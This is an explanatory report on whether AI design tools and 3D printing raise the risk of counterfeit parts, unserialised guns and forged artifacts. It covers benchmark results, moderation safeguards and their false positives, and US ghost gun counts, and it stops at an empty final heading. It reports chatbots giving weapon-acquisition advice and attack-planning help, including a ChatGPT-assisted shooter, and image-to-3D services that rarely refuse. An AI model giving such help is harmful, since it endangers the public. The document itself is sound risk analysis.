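# AI design tools and 3D printing as a route to counterfeit parts, unserialised weapons and forged artifacts

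## How a digital design becomes a printed object

3D printing, also called additive manufacturing, builds an object layer by layer from a digital design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in *3D Printing of Medical Devices* that the design can start as a computer drawing or as a scan of something that already exists, such as an MRI image of a patient. The method dates from the 1980s, and for a long time engineers used it mostly for prototypes. Printers have since become cheap household goods, and AI software can now produce a design from a sentence or a photograph, so a person who cannot draw a part may still be able to print one.

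Most of what people print is harmless, but the same tools can help someone make counterfeit parts, guns without serial numbers and fake antiquities. How much they help, and where anyone could intervene, depends on the steps between the idea and the finished object, all of which a shelf bracket also goes through.

### Getting a shape

Suppose the plastic L-shaped bracket under a bookshelf snaps and the shop no longer sells it. To print a replacement, the owner needs a digital version. Someone may have posted one on a file-sharing site. If not, she can measure the broken bracket and draw it in computer-aided design (CAD) software, or glue it together and scan it. She can also ask an AI tool to design one.

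Text-to-CAD systems turn a written description into an editable engineering drawing. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (de Curtò, Guillén and de Zarzà, 2026) tested one set-up on 97 simple parts, including L-brackets. For an L-bracket, the language model only fills in a form with the type of part and, in millimetres, the length of each leg, the thickness and the width. An ordinary program then builds two rectangular blocks, rotates one by 90 degrees and joins them. The prompt also supplied workshop knowledge that a customer would leave out, for instance that an M5 screw, which is 5 mm across, needs a 5.5 mm hole. The best models almost always produced a closed surface, but scored just under 0.9 out of 1 on having the right holes, dimensions and edges.

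An image-to-3D model infers a full shape from one or more pictures, including sides the camera missed. A photograph of the bracket contains no measurements, so the owner would have to scale the result against a length she knows. She would also have to use other software to mend gaps in the surface. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models*, treat both steps as within reach of ordinary users with no CAD training. Schwaar (2026), in *Image to Model*, tried three such services, with subscriptions from about $12 to $18 a month, and found them good for decorative objects and quick prototypes but no replacement for CAD. A model could look right from one angle and wrong from another, which hardly matters for a figurine but would make a bracket unusable if its holes were 3 mm out of place.

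Engineers were already using the term "generative design" for software that optimises a shape against loads. The owner would mark where the screws hold the bracket, how heavy the books are and how much plastic she will allow. The software calculates how the load travels through a solid block, removes material that carries little of it, and repeats. It usually aims for the lowest compliance, which is the force on the part multiplied by the distance the part gives way under it. An AI model that produces shapes from text or pictures works from patterns in its training examples, and does no such calculation unless someone adds one. The two methods are now merging, and the term covers both. *TopoStyle* (2026) adds generative AI to load optimisation so that designers can sketch and revise as they go, and *OAT3D* (2026) trains a generative model to do the optimising. *OAT3D* warns that its designs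 may not be manufacturable, and that a manufactured one may fail certification without more rigorous validation.

### A mesh is not an engineering drawing

*StepCAD* (Nehme and Ahmed, 2026) notes that scans, load-optimised shapes and AI-generated models commonly come out as meshes. A mesh file describes an object's surface as many small triangles. The most familiar format is STL, which the printer company 3D Systems first documented in 1988. The Library of Congress' *STL (STereoLithography) File Format Family* explains that an STL file stores the corners of each triangle and the direction it faces, with no standard way to add colour or texture. The file also has no unit of length, so a 60 could mean millimetres or inches. A plain block takes twelve triangles, but round holes take far more because triangles are flat. The program that de Curtò and colleagues used draws a hole with 96 straight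 sides, so the wall of one screw hole takes 192 triangles.

A full CAD drawing also holds the steps that built the shape. *Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests* (2026) describes it as a program, a sequence of modelling operations that produces a solid with exact faces, edges and corners when run. If the new shelf is 10 mm deeper, the owner changes one number in the drawing, and the holes can move with it. With only a mesh, she has to edit the triangles or start again.

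STEP files, which companies often use to exchange designs, fall between a mesh and an editable model. They keep exact surfaces but usually lose the building steps and the links between dimensions. In *From Static Models to Editable CAD*, Lee, Lee and Kang (2026) add that many dimensions exist only to fit a neighbouring part. A copy can therefore match the original's outline closely and still not fit. Software is starting to restore the missing information. Lee and colleagues rebuilt adjustable versions of five parts of a mechanism from STEP files, and the rebuilt shapes overlapped the originals by 0.984 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. They had exact surfaces to work from, whereas *StepCAD* starts from a mesh. It recovers a workable sequence of building steps, but Nehme and Ahmed do not claim that it recovers what the designer intended.

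### From file to finished bracket

The owner next opens the mesh in a slicer, the program that cuts a design into layers and writes the printer's instructions. There she chooses the plastic, how solid the inside should be and which way up to print the bracket. The mesh contains none of these choices, and they determine much of the bracket's strength. Layers come apart more easily than a single layer tears, so a bracket printed upright may snap under a load that one printed on its side would hold.

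The slicer produces G-code, a long list of commands for movement, plastic flow, temperature and timing. In the most common process, described in *Engineering Attack Vectors and Detecting Anomalies in Additive Manufacturing* (Hasan, Sternhagen and Roy, 2026), the printer follows the list line by line while a heated nozzle lays down melted plastic in layers.

The owner then finishes the bracket by snapping off temporary supports and cleaning out the holes with a drill, and fixes it to the wall with screws from a hardware shop. Medical devices need more steps, including the controlled cooling, polishing and sterilisation listed in FDA's *Process of 3D Printing Medical Devices*. Manufacturers can check the shape of each piece quickly and without damage. Testing its strength may destroy it, so they prove in advance that the process gives sound parts and then monitor the process.

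At each stage somebody could, in principle, look at the bracket:

| Stage | Who could look | What they would find |
|---|---|---|
| Request to an AI tool | The company running the tool | The words or photograph, and the resulting shape |
| Mesh file | A file-sharing site, or anyone who receives the file | The outer surface and whatever title the uploader typed; no material and no purpose |
| Slicer | The slicer's publisher, if the program checks designs or sends them online | The surface, the layers and the choice of material |
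| G-code | The printer's maker, through software in the machine; a printing service | Thousands of movements, from which software can rebuild an approximate shape |
| Printing | People in the room, or a camera | A half-built bracket |
| Finished object | A buyer, a customs officer, the police, a laboratory | Shape, size, material and surface marks; strength only through testing |

Checks on files all fail if the owner draws, slices and prints the bracket on machines that never go online, because no outsider sees a file. A finished object is harder to hide if its maker wants to sell it or use it in public. Checking the object can come too late, though, because police may first see a gun after a shooting.

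### What printers can make, and how many there are

A desktop plastic printer can make the bracket, as well as toys, flowerpots, drone parts and film props. The main limit is the material, since common printing plastic will hold up books but would soften next to a hot engine. *‘It’s not going to work’* (Lieb, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives printer prices starting at several hundred dollars. Prices go lower in China, where *增长近110%，3D打印不再“吃灰”* (财联社, 2026), a financial news agency report, describes machines in the thousand-yuan range, which starts at roughly $140.

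Most industrial metal printers build a part by spreading thin layers of metal powder and fusing the shape into each one. The market research firm CONTEXT, in *Quarterly Global Industrial 3D Printer Shipments Surge* (2026), defines industrial printers as those priced above $100,000 and entry-level printers as those below $2,500. Manufacturers in China use the metal machines to make titanium phone frames and hinges for folding phones. *85.9%、681万台，出口量质齐升！3D打印产业“加速跑”开辟应用新空间* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster (央视网), describes an aircraft engine cooling component with many fine internal holes that used to take more than a month to make from several moulded pieces and now takes a day to make in one piece. Industrial printers can therefore make strong metal parts, but hobbyists can't afford the machines and would have to order the parts from a printing service.

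Nobody has a good count of the printers in use. Lieb quotes Bill Decker, head of a trade body called the Association of 3D Printing, who estimates that the number worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to over 3 million. Trade figures suggest this estimate is too low. Chinese customs data in *China’s 5 Million-Printer Export Year Signals Desktop AM at Scale* show exports of about 535,000 printers in 2017 and 5.03 million in 2025, most of them desktop plastic machines. Close to 2 million of the 2025 exports went to the United States. 央视网 reports another 6.81 million for January to October 2026, nearly double the same months a year earlier. CONTEXT's separate count also suggests a higher total. Tom's Hardware used it to report more than a million entry-level shipments worldwide in the first quarter of 2025.

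Export figures don't show how many printers are in use, since some machines break, sit in warehouses or go unused. But even if half the printers that China exported in those 22 months never ran, almost six million would remain, so Decker's figure is probably far too low. Any control that depends on new hardware inside the printer has to account for the millions of machines that people already own.

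Some of these printers are in print farms, which run many consumer machines together to make goods in volume. 财联社 cites an incomplete tally of about 300,000 printers across several thousand Chinese farms, the largest known of which has 15,000.

### Three harms, and the records that guard against them

A counterfeit part is one that a seller passes off as another maker's work, or as meeting a standard it does not meet. An unserialised weapon, often called a ghost gun, is a firearm or regulated firearm part with no serial number. A forged artifact is a recent object that someone passes off as old, or as the work of a particular artist or culture.

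The owner of the bracket has done none of this. If she sold copies under the shelf company's name, the same file and printer would produce counterfeits. The same is true of replica antiquities. The British Museum lets anyone download a scan of a queen from the Lewis chessmen, and a print of it becomes a forgery only when somebody lies about what it is. Checking the file cannot reveal whether someone will later lie about the print. Weapon parts differ because their shape partly identifies them, although a harmless pipe can look much like a gun part. It therefore makes sense that proposals to have printers refuse certain designs have concentrated on guns.

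For each harm there is a record that honest makers or owners keep, and each record proves less than people tend to assume.

A **serial number** is a unique code that a manufacturer marks on a gun. It links the gun to manufacturing and sales records, so police who recover the weapon can trace it to the dealer and often to the first buyer. It does not prove who holds the gun now or who fired it. A missing number does not prove that the gun was 3D-printed, because someone may have built it from a kit, machined the parts from metal, or ground the number off a factory weapon.

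A **part certificate** is a signed statement from the manufacturer or an authorised inspector that a particular part or batch conforms to an approved design and has passed its checks. It covers properties a buyer cannot see, such as strength. Two brackets that look the same can bear very different loads, and the evidence for their strength lies largely in how they were made. However, the certificate cannot prove that the part delivered is the one it describes.

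A **provenance record** is the documented history of where an object came from and who has owned it: excavation notes, receipts, old photographs, auction catalogues. A good record shows that an object of that description existed before the suspected forger could have made it, but does not establish that the object being examined is the same one. Printing from a scan makes the two harder to tell apart, since the copy will match the old description and photograph very closely.

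### What an assessor has to find out

Someone deciding which controls are worth having needs to answer four questions, and to answer them separately for counterfeit parts, weapons and artifacts.

1. **What does AI add?** People could draw, scan or download a shape before these tools existed. The quantity to estimate is the marginal risk, meaning the harm a tool adds beyond what people could already do without it. For the bracket, AI may save an evening of learning CAD. For a part that must fit to a fraction of a millimetre, it may save much less.
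2. **How large is the harm now?** Counts of seized guns or fake parts often do not separate printed objects from the rest, so the total for a whole category can greatly overstate what printers contribute.
3. **What would catch it?** The answer has to name a stage in the table, a person or a program doing the looking there, and something visible at that stage that separates the harmful object from a harmless one.
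4. **Has that worked?** The evidence to look for is a record of real files, print jobs or objects that the control caught, along with the harmless ones it stopped by mistake.

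## Estimating what AI design tools add for a misuser

Designing a printed object is only one of the steps a person must complete to do harm with it. To estimate how much risk an AI design tool adds, an assessor can list the steps, identify the one that holds most people back, and count only the steps the tool makes easier. If people can already get a good design, the tool adds little risk, however good it is.

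### The steps from intent to harm

The same list works for guns, counterfeit parts and forged antiquities:

| Step | What the misuser needs | What an AI design tool might change |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A reason to try, and enough confidence to start | More people may try if the work looks easy |
| Design | A file with the right shape and size | Most of the effect, if there is one |
| Fabrication | A printer or a printing service, and prints that come out properly | Little, though a chatbot can help with failed prints |
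| Material and other parts | Something strong enough or convincing enough, plus whatever a printer cannot make | Almost nothing |
| Assembly | Pieces that fit, and the skill to put them together | A chatbot can advise; a badly fitting design makes this step harder |
| Avoiding discovery | A way past buyers, customs officers, police or experts | Little, except where software compares files with a list of known designs |

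The steps multiply. Suppose N people try, and d, f, m, a and v are the chances that one of them gets through design, fabrication, materials, assembly and avoiding discovery, each given success at the steps before it. If a success causes harm H on average, then

expected harm = N × d × f × m × a × v × H

A tool that helps only with design can at best raise d, the share of people trying who can get a workable design, to 1, so it can multiply the existing harm by at most 1/d. That limit is about 1.1 if nine in ten could already get a workable design, and 5 if only one in five could. Improving the tool further would not strengthen a weak material or reassure a suspicious buyer.

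The formula leaves out substitution. Someone who cannot print a gun may buy one instead, and the assessor should subtract the harm that person would have done anyway. N is also hard to estimate, because people who would never have learned CAD may try once a website can do the drawing for them. The value of d varies from close to 1 for a mechanical engineer to much lower for a teenager with a printer and a photograph. It makes sense to start with the teenager, who has more to gain from the tool.

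### What a photograph is enough to produce

Liu and colleagues studied roughly that kind of misuser, someone with no professional CAD skills who uses an image-to-3D model to turn a picture into a design and prints it at home. They collected 114 pictures of objects that the law restricts in several countries and sorted them into three categories. The first covers objects whose shape alone can injure people, even in plastic. The second covers components and templates, such as gun parts, keys and housings for card-fraud devices, which become dangerous when they fit something else. The third covers replicas that look enough like a real gun to frighten someone. Adding versions with a different viewpoint, poorer image quality or a changed surface appearance brought the total to 1,057 pictures. They tested six image-to-3D models, four that anyone can download and two commercial services.

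Two AI models that can interpret images viewed each 3D shape from several sides and scored, from 1 to 5, how well it had kept the features that make the object harmful. For the original pictures, the six models being graded averaged between 3.12 and 3.66. These averages use the higher of the two scores for each object, to avoid missing dangerous results. With the mean of the two scores, the range is 2.86 to 3.36.

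On this scale, a 3 means the shape and proportions are right but fine details, such as an edge or a slot, are smoothed over or imprecise. At 4 and above, the working features are clearly present. A typical result therefore looked right but would need more work before it could function mechanically. A separate grade for features that matter in use, such as grips, holes and slots, was slightly lower, at 2.89 to 3.29.

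The AI grades are moderately reliable. Five people rated each of 240 results from two of the models, and the AI graders ranked the results in a broadly similar order, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. The five people did not agree especially well with one another either, at least on the better model. The grades are good enough to show that one image-to-3D model keeps more harmful detail than another, but not that any particular object works.

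Picture quality affected scores less than one might hope, with no statistically distinguishable difference between mildly and moderately degraded pictures on any of the six models. The best downloadable model scored about as well as the best commercial service, so a company can do only so much to prevent misuse by policing its own website.

The baseline is the most useful part of the study for estimating marginal risk. Liu and colleagues searched three public file-sharing sites for 83 of their objects and found a broadly similar item for 71 (85.54%), but a precise match for only 35 (42.17%). Either share can stand in for d. A perfect AI tool could raise the supply of designs by a factor of at most 1.17 if a similar item is good enough for the misuser's purpose, or at most 2.37 if only an exact match will do.

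Both ceilings are rough. The researchers chose the objects to suit a test of image-to-3D models, so the list doesn't show which objects criminals want most. Checking only three sites, a small part of what is available, makes the ceilings too high, as does leaving out that someone with the real object can measure or scan it. Counting every file on a sharing site as a working design could make them too low, because some files may be badly made.

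The exact matches were mostly standard shapes and famous guns with a hobbyist following. The sites lacked one-off items, such as the key to a particular lock, accessories for obscure guns, and card-fraud devices. The image-to-3D models scored best, at close to 4, on guns and on simple weapons that are dangerous because of their overall shape. They scored somewhat lower on keys and card-fraud devices, which must be accurate to the millimetre. The tools therefore did better on objects that people could already download than on those for which they would add most.

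### What happened when the researchers printed ten objects

Liu and colleagues also printed ten objects in the usual cheap plastic on a consumer machine, using equipment that cost under $1,000 in total. They picked the ten from the highest-scoring results of one commercial service, so these are close to the best the tools could do and are weak evidence of how an ordinary attempt would turn out.

The simple hand-held weapons worked to a degree, in that they fitted an adult hand and damaged cardboard when someone struck it with them. Two replica handguns looked nearly real in poor light. A plastic copy of a restricted luggage key went all the way into its lock but was too weak to turn it and twisted instead. A locksmith then cut a metal key from the plastic one, and the metal key opened the lock.

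That last result shows that a picture can contain enough detail to make a working copy, but it is weak evidence of marginal risk because the key's design had leaked years before and was already on file-sharing sites. A better test would use a key that has never been public and a locksmith who is asked to copy it without knowing about the experiment.

The researchers did not test the other components, for legal and ethical reasons. They measured a conversion device, a small part that makes a semi-automatic gun fire automatically, and judged its critical dimensions to be within tolerance, although their own measurements put one of them more than a quarter over its target. They thought the error could be corrected but did not test a corrected part. They also checked that the housing for a card-fraud device had room for a card and a reader, but did not build the device.

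The study shows that image-to-3D tools readily reproduce the outward shape of restricted objects. It does not show that the results work as finished objects, except for a few of the simplest, and Liu and colleagues say they did not set out to prove that. They deliberately excluded anything whose danger depends on hidden mechanisms, electronics or precise engineering drawings. They also used one printer and one plastic, so stronger materials could give different results.

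### How well AI designs parts that have to fit

A replica only has to look right, but a replacement hinge or a gun component has to fit another part, so a misuser would do better with a text-to-CAD system, which works with real dimensions. The consumer versions were poor in June 2025. In *Do Free Text-to-3D Model Generators Really Work?*, Schwaar (2025) asked three free tools for a simple hexagonal nut of a stated size, and every result needed editing in CAD software before use. The general-purpose models of late 2026 are far better at this, though still unreliable.

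*MUSE* (Dong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 106 written briefs for objects such as chairs, tables and card holders, most of them in several pieces. Each brief listed the pieces, how they join and how much gap to leave between them. A design passed only if the program that generated it ran, the shapes were sound and did not overlap, the right pieces met in the right way, and an AI judge thought from the drawings that the object would do its job. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 57.55% of the briefs in a single attempt, compared with 34.91% for GPT-5.5 and 1.89% (two designs) for the much older GPT-4o.

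Even when GPT-6 Astra chose a suitable joint, the gap was off by a third of a millimetre on average, among the joints the software could measure. A chair leg might tolerate that error, but a plastic push-fit joint might jam or fall apart. Nobody built the reference designs, so all of these results come from digital models.

Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, tested GPT-6 Astra on real engineering work and let it check and revise its own designs. In the 12 jobs that started from a written description, it met every listed requirement, and 11 of the 12 designs were sound solids. Some of the designs still had gaps where pieces should join, or moving parts with nothing to drive them, because the requirements did not mention these things.

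Engineering drawings were a harder test of fit. Three of the jobs based on drawings involved several parts. One set fitted together, one had overlapping parts, and one could not be assembled because features were missing and dimensions were wrong. The simplest written descriptions took 42 minutes on average, and the complex ones took more than an hour and a half.

Given seven views of an object but no dimensions, GPT-6 Astra reproduced the outline very well, with an average overlap between 0.879 and 0.992. But the surfaces of its copies were up to 80 mm out of place. Rescaling a copy from one known length would correct its size but not the errors in proportion that Zou and colleagues also found.

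High overlap scores for copied parts are easy to misread for the same reason. *CADMAGEDDON* (2026) presents a system that rebuilds editable designs from existing shapes and can run on the user's own computer. The paper reports an overlap of 0.995 on 1,000 parts, measured on a grid of 64 cells along each side. On a part 100 mm long, one cell is about 1.6 mm wide, so a copy could score almost perfectly and still be too loose or too tight. The result does show, however, that a person who already has a scan or a mesh can now recover most of an engineering drawing without sending the file to any company.

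Zou and colleagues conclude that a professional still has to check the output. The people AI helps most are the least able to do this, which keeps the marginal risk down for precise parts. Some risk remains because plastic is cheap and a patient person can print a part, see where it jams, and ask for a change. Measuring how many rounds a beginner needs would be more useful to an assessor than another on-screen benchmark.

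The models that people can download and run privately are weaker at design. The best of them in Dong and colleagues' test, GLM-5.1, passed 15.09% of the briefs. *IndustrialCAD-1400* (2026) tests the design of whole machines, such as pump assemblies and conveyors. Models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax scored from 53 to 68 out of 100 on it, but the scores measured only whether the designs looked right from three angles, not whether the parts fit. For now, a misuser who wants the most accurate engineering help has to ask a company that can see the request. Open models have been improving quickly and will probably reach the present level of GPT-6 Astra, so this limit is temporary.

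### Where design is the bottleneck

For **weapons**, design is usually not the hardest step. Hobbyists have spent years refining files for common guns, so someone content with a standard pattern has little need of AI. It is harder to make a gun that works. Ordinary printing plastic withstands the pressure of a cartridge badly, so the maker needs other components as well as ammunition. Conversion devices are small and their designs already circulate, so d is high for them too. AI may add more for unusual items, such as an accessory for a rare gun, but fit matters for these items and the tools are weakest there.

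That answer may be incomplete, because a newly generated shape may not resemble anything in a catalogue of known gun files, and software that tries to recognise weapon parts before printing could miss it. The tool would then raise v, the chance of avoiding discovery, even though it did little for d.

How much AI adds for **counterfeit parts** depends on what the part does. Buyers judge a decorative car wheel cap by eye, nobody may have posted a file for it, and a small seller may have only a catalogue photograph. Design can then be the main obstacle, and image-to-3D tools remove much of it. A counterfeiter working in volume can buy one genuine cap and scan it, so d was already close to 1 for him, and AI saves some labour.

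For a part that carries a load, such as a brake component, the shape is the easiest requirement to meet. The counterfeiter also needs the right metal, a printing process that leaves no hidden flaws, and a certificate that a buyer will accept, and a design tool supplies none of these. AI could still increase the number of bad parts that fail in use, because a part that looks right and fits tolerably is easier to sell, whatever its strength. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, and Liu and colleagues did not include counterfeits in their test.

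**Forged artifacts** seem to be the harm that shape-making tools suit best, since a figurine doesn't have to fit anything or bear a load. The six image-to-3D models scored between 3.55 and 3.96 for plain visual likeness, higher than on either of the grades that concern use. In a 2026 trial of three such services, Schwaar likewise found them good for decorative objects. A score at the lower end of that range still means surfaces that are too smooth, which an expert looking for tool marks and wear would notice.

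Many famous artifacts already have a free scan, so for them AI adds nothing. A forger has little use for a copy of a famous piece because the original's location is well known. He would rather have an unknown object of a familiar type, which a generative tool can offer but a scan library can't. Competent sculptors could always make such objects, so the tool mostly increases the number of people who can try. They still need a convincing material, signs of age and a provenance record, which have always been the hard parts of forgery.

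### Crimes that involved AI

No publicly documented crime appears to have depended on a design made by AI. Showing that one did would require evidence that an AI tool produced the shape, that the offender used the resulting object, and that he could not easily have found or drawn the design some other way. A chat log or file history could settle the first point, but police do not routinely publish either.

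The nearest case is a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. According to a *Mother Jones* investigation, as summarised by Armed with Reason (2026) in *GVPanorama*, ChatGPT's advice helped the killer build 3D-printed guns and plan the attack. The summary mentions no AI-generated design and does not establish that the killer fired the printed guns at the school. If the account is right, the help came during fabrication and assembly, where, according to the table above, a design tool adds little and a chatbot adds something. An assessor who looks only at image-to-3D and text-to-CAD tools would miss this help.

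There has also been at least one demonstration, a small-calibre printed handgun covered in Tom's Hardware's *Gun-rights activist unveils world's first 'AI-made' 3D-printed firearm*. It was a publicity event, not a crime, and the label "AI-made" doesn't show how much a knowledgeable person contributed. Many people now have both a printer and a chatbot, so the lack of confirmed cases is evidence that design was not what held most offenders back. That evidence is mild because the better tools are a few months old and investigators may not ask where a file came from.

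### What the tools refuse to do

The two commercial image-to-3D services that Liu and colleagues tested refused only three requests, or 0.28%. All three refusals came from one company, whose error message cited a "violation of content policy". The refused images were blurred or noisy versions of pictures that had gone through when clean. The company evidently has a rule, but these refusals look more like accidents than enforcement. Liu and colleagues told the developers of both services about the problem in January 2026 and had received no reply when they submitted the paper.

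Chatbots refuse more often. For *The Safety Divide*, the Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, gave 17 open models ten prompts, ten times each. A prompt about obtaining unserialised guns and silencers produced harmful content 68% of the time, the highest rate of the ten prompts. Some answers contained advice on buying illegally, and one model added tips on building a gun.

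That figure is poor evidence about design help, because the prompt asked mainly how to buy such items. ADL found harmful content by searching for keywords such as "weapon", which can also appear in an answer that warns the user off. People reviewed some of the answers, but ADL accepts that some may still be in the wrong category. It also set a lower bar for refusing this prompt than for its most dangerous ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody checked whether the advice would have worked, and wrong advice about guns would be of little help to a misuser.

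For comparison, ADL ran two of OpenAI's closed models on the same ten prompts. GPT-4o refused 82% of the time and produced no harmful content by ADL's measure. The newer GPT-5 refused 69% of the time and produced harmful content in 26% of answers. ADL suggests the difference is partly due to policy, because OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give a partial or general answer where GPT-4o would have refused. Refusal rates alone are therefore a poor measure of harm, because the answers a model does give can range from general and harmless to detailed and very harmful.

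The current closed models do not refuse reliably either. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, November 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users had obtained help planning such attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Usage policies have even less force with open models. ADL notes that developers often rely on a licence or written policy to set out what people may do with a model, but cannot enforce it once someone has downloaded the files. Microsoft, for example, recommends safety filters to people running open models but does not require them.

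### What it costs to stop harmful shapes

To see whether image-to-3D services could do better, Liu and colleagues first tried checking the uploaded picture. Four existing image moderators, built mainly to catch sexual and violent pictures, caught between 0 and 27.3% of the harmful inputs. A clean product photograph of a restricted component contains nothing they are designed to detect. The researchers then trained their own moderator on the relevant kinds of object. It caught 87% of harmful inputs but wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless lookalikes, such as toy guns and jewellery. When the researchers tampered with the pictures, its success rate on components fell from about 90% to about 70%.

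They next tried to retrain the image-to-3D models so that a picture of a weapon would produce a plain cube. This worked reasonably well on one model, though it somewhat reduced the quality of ordinary objects. It failed on models with a different internal design, where any setting strong enough to suppress weapons also broke harmless shapes into fragments.

In the last check, on the finished 3D shape, the best classifier was right more than 85% of the time overall but only 67.3% of the time on the harmless lookalikes. A much simpler method that compares distances between random points on the surface got 87.6% of the lookalikes right. Geometry alone is not enough to tell whether a gun-shaped object is a toy, and the two methods evidently make different mistakes.

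Combining the checks gave much better protection:

| Checks in use | Harmful shapes that still got through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Picture check | About 30% | About 4% |
| Picture check and retrained model | Under 5% | About 11% |
| All of these and a check on the finished shape | Under 1% | 11% |

Where retraining was not possible, the picture check and the shape check together still let through about 6%.

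With an 11% false-positive rate, a service whose customers are nearly all harmless would mostly block legitimate requests. Suppose it receives a million requests, and one in a thousand is for a restricted object. The full set of checks would stop at least 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests and about 110,000 harmless ones, or about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one. The company could send flagged requests to a human reviewer instead of blocking them, but it would need to review over 110,000. The proportion of harmful requests in this example is invented, and services have not published the real one. If it is lower, the checks would stop even more harmless requests for each harmful one.

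The picture check alone may be the better choice for many services. It stopped about 70% of the harmful shapes and blocked about 4% of harmless requests. Retraining the model to catch most of the remaining harmful shapes nearly tripled the number of harmless requests blocked. Both approaches protect only against people who use the company's website. Someone who downloads an open image-to-3D model can skip the checks on pictures and finished shapes, and the best open model in the study kept as much harmful detail as the best commercial one.

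## Counting 3D-printed and other unserialised weapons

The importance of better design tools depends on whether police find a few hundred printed guns a year or tens of thousands. Official US totals for unserialised weapons run to tens of thousands, but most of those guns were made from kits, not 3D-printed.

### What goes into a total

The frame of a pistol, or the receiver of a rifle, is the main structural part that holds the firing parts. US law treats it as a firearm in its own right, and a licensed manufacturer must put the serial number on it. Counts of unserialised weapons usually combine three kinds of object:

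- **Kit guns.** Companies sold nearly finished frames, often boxed with the other parts, and the buyer completed the gun at home. This does not require a printer.
- **Guns with printed frames.** The maker prints the frame and usually adds factory-made metal parts. Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025), a paper from a US gun-control group, describes this as the most common kind of printed gun in the United States.
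- **Conversion devices.** These fire nothing by themselves, but federal law classes each one as a machine gun even when nobody has fitted it to a weapon. Some are printed and some are metal.

Almost entirely plastic guns also exist, but they are rare.

A raid in Kaiapoi, New Zealand, on 20 October 2026 shows how much a count can depend on the definition of a firearm. New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026) reported a cache of over 300 "firearms, parts, and ammunition". The detailed list has five working printed guns, two cut-down firearms, 33 rounds of ammunition and 358 printed parts, including 50 receivers and 64 springs. Otago Daily Times' *'Consequences could be devastating'* (2026) carried a headline about hundreds of printed guns. An official who counted only working printed guns would record five, and one who followed the American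 definition, which counts receivers, would record at least 50.

### The federal series

The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) publishes the longest national series, which counts "privately made firearms" that police recovered in suspected crimes and submitted to ATF's tracing system. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* gives the totals up to 2023 and a separate count of conversion devices from 2019. California's justice department keeps its own count, which the California Office of Gun Violence Prevention's *California's Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis* (2024) lists by year.

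| Year | ATF: all privately made firearms | Conversion devices in that total | Remainder | California: ghost guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,629 | not given | not given | 326 |
| 2018 | 2,648 | not given | not given | 687 |
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 | 1,572 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 | 5,490 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 | 10,877 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 | 10,098 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 | 8,340 |

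ATF does not say how many of these weapons were printed. It reports that police were encountering printed guns more often, but it did not improve how its tracing system records them until August 2024, after the series ends.

The remainder column is the published total minus the devices. The published total rose slightly in 2023, but the remainder fell by about 11%. The subtraction is rough because some devices were evidently recorded under other weapon types. Another ATF table, which sorts the same weapons by type, lists only 6,296 machine guns, machine-gun parts and conversion devices for 2022 and 2023 together, compared with 8,740 devices in the yearly figures. An officer who found a device fitted to a pistol may have recorded the pistol, in which case the subtraction removes some real guns.

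In North Dakota, conversion devices account for nearly all the privately made firearms that police submitted. Police submitted 17 such firearms in the five years to 2021 and 998 in the next two years. The state's count of conversion devices for 2019 to 2023 is 980, so few of the 998 were homemade pistols.

### How much of the rise is better recording?

ATF attributes the national increase partly to more weapons and partly to officers learning to recognise them. It has to reach about 700,000 officers in some 18,000 agencies to teach them this. For better recording to explain the whole rise, police in 2017 would have had to overlook, or fail to submit, about 94% of the unserialised weapons they found. This is more plausible given that several police departments told The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, that they did not track ghost guns at all.

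California is a better test because state law has long required police to report every recovered crime gun. According to the state's office, police can miss a ghost gun because it looks like a famous brand, carries a fake serial number, or passes for a factory gun whose number someone has filed off. Most of California's surge in ghost guns looks real because the other categories also grew, when they should have shrunk if officers had merely started to label ghost guns correctly. Other guns without a legible number went from 1,759 in 2019 to 2,253 in 2021, and guns with serial numbers rose by 9%. The true number of ghost guns was probably higher than the recorded one.

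Recovery counts include only the guns that police find. Court documents show that one company sold more than 200,000 kits into California between 2017 and 2023. Police there recovered 37,064 ghost guns of every make from 2018 to 2023, so they had not recovered most of the kits. Recoveries can also rise because police search harder, even while gun crime falls.

### Counts that do separate printed guns

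The best-known figures for printed guns come from Everytown, which asks city police departments for their records. Everytown (2025) reported a rise of nearly 1,000% over five years in 20 large cities. NPR's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* gives the underlying counts as 32 guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024.

Everytown campaigns for controls on printers and has an interest in publicising an increase, but the underlying records are the police's. Although 28 cities now collect this information, the comparison uses the same 20 throughout, so new cities joining cannot explain the rise. The comparison does not correct for officers getting better at spotting printed frames. That could explain the whole rise only if officers in 2020 missed nine out of ten. Better recognition probably explains some of the rise, but it is hard to believe that it explains most of it.

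New York is the only city where the number of printed ghost guns can be compared with the total for several years. Its police recovered 400 ghost guns in 2023 and had recovered 382 in 2024 by the time The Trace reported that November. NPR reported 33 printed guns for 2023 and 123 for 2024. If both sets of figures use the same definition, printed guns rose from about 8% of the city's ghost guns to somewhat under a third in a year.

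*NYC ghost gun seizures remain below their recent peak* (Kriegstein, 2026) reported that New York police had seized 199 ghost guns in 2026 up to 10 August, compared with 168 by the same date in 2025 and 304 in 2024. Ghost guns made up about 6% of all the guns police had seized by then in 2026. A police spokesperson said that printed guns were still increasing but gave no number.

### A rough national estimate

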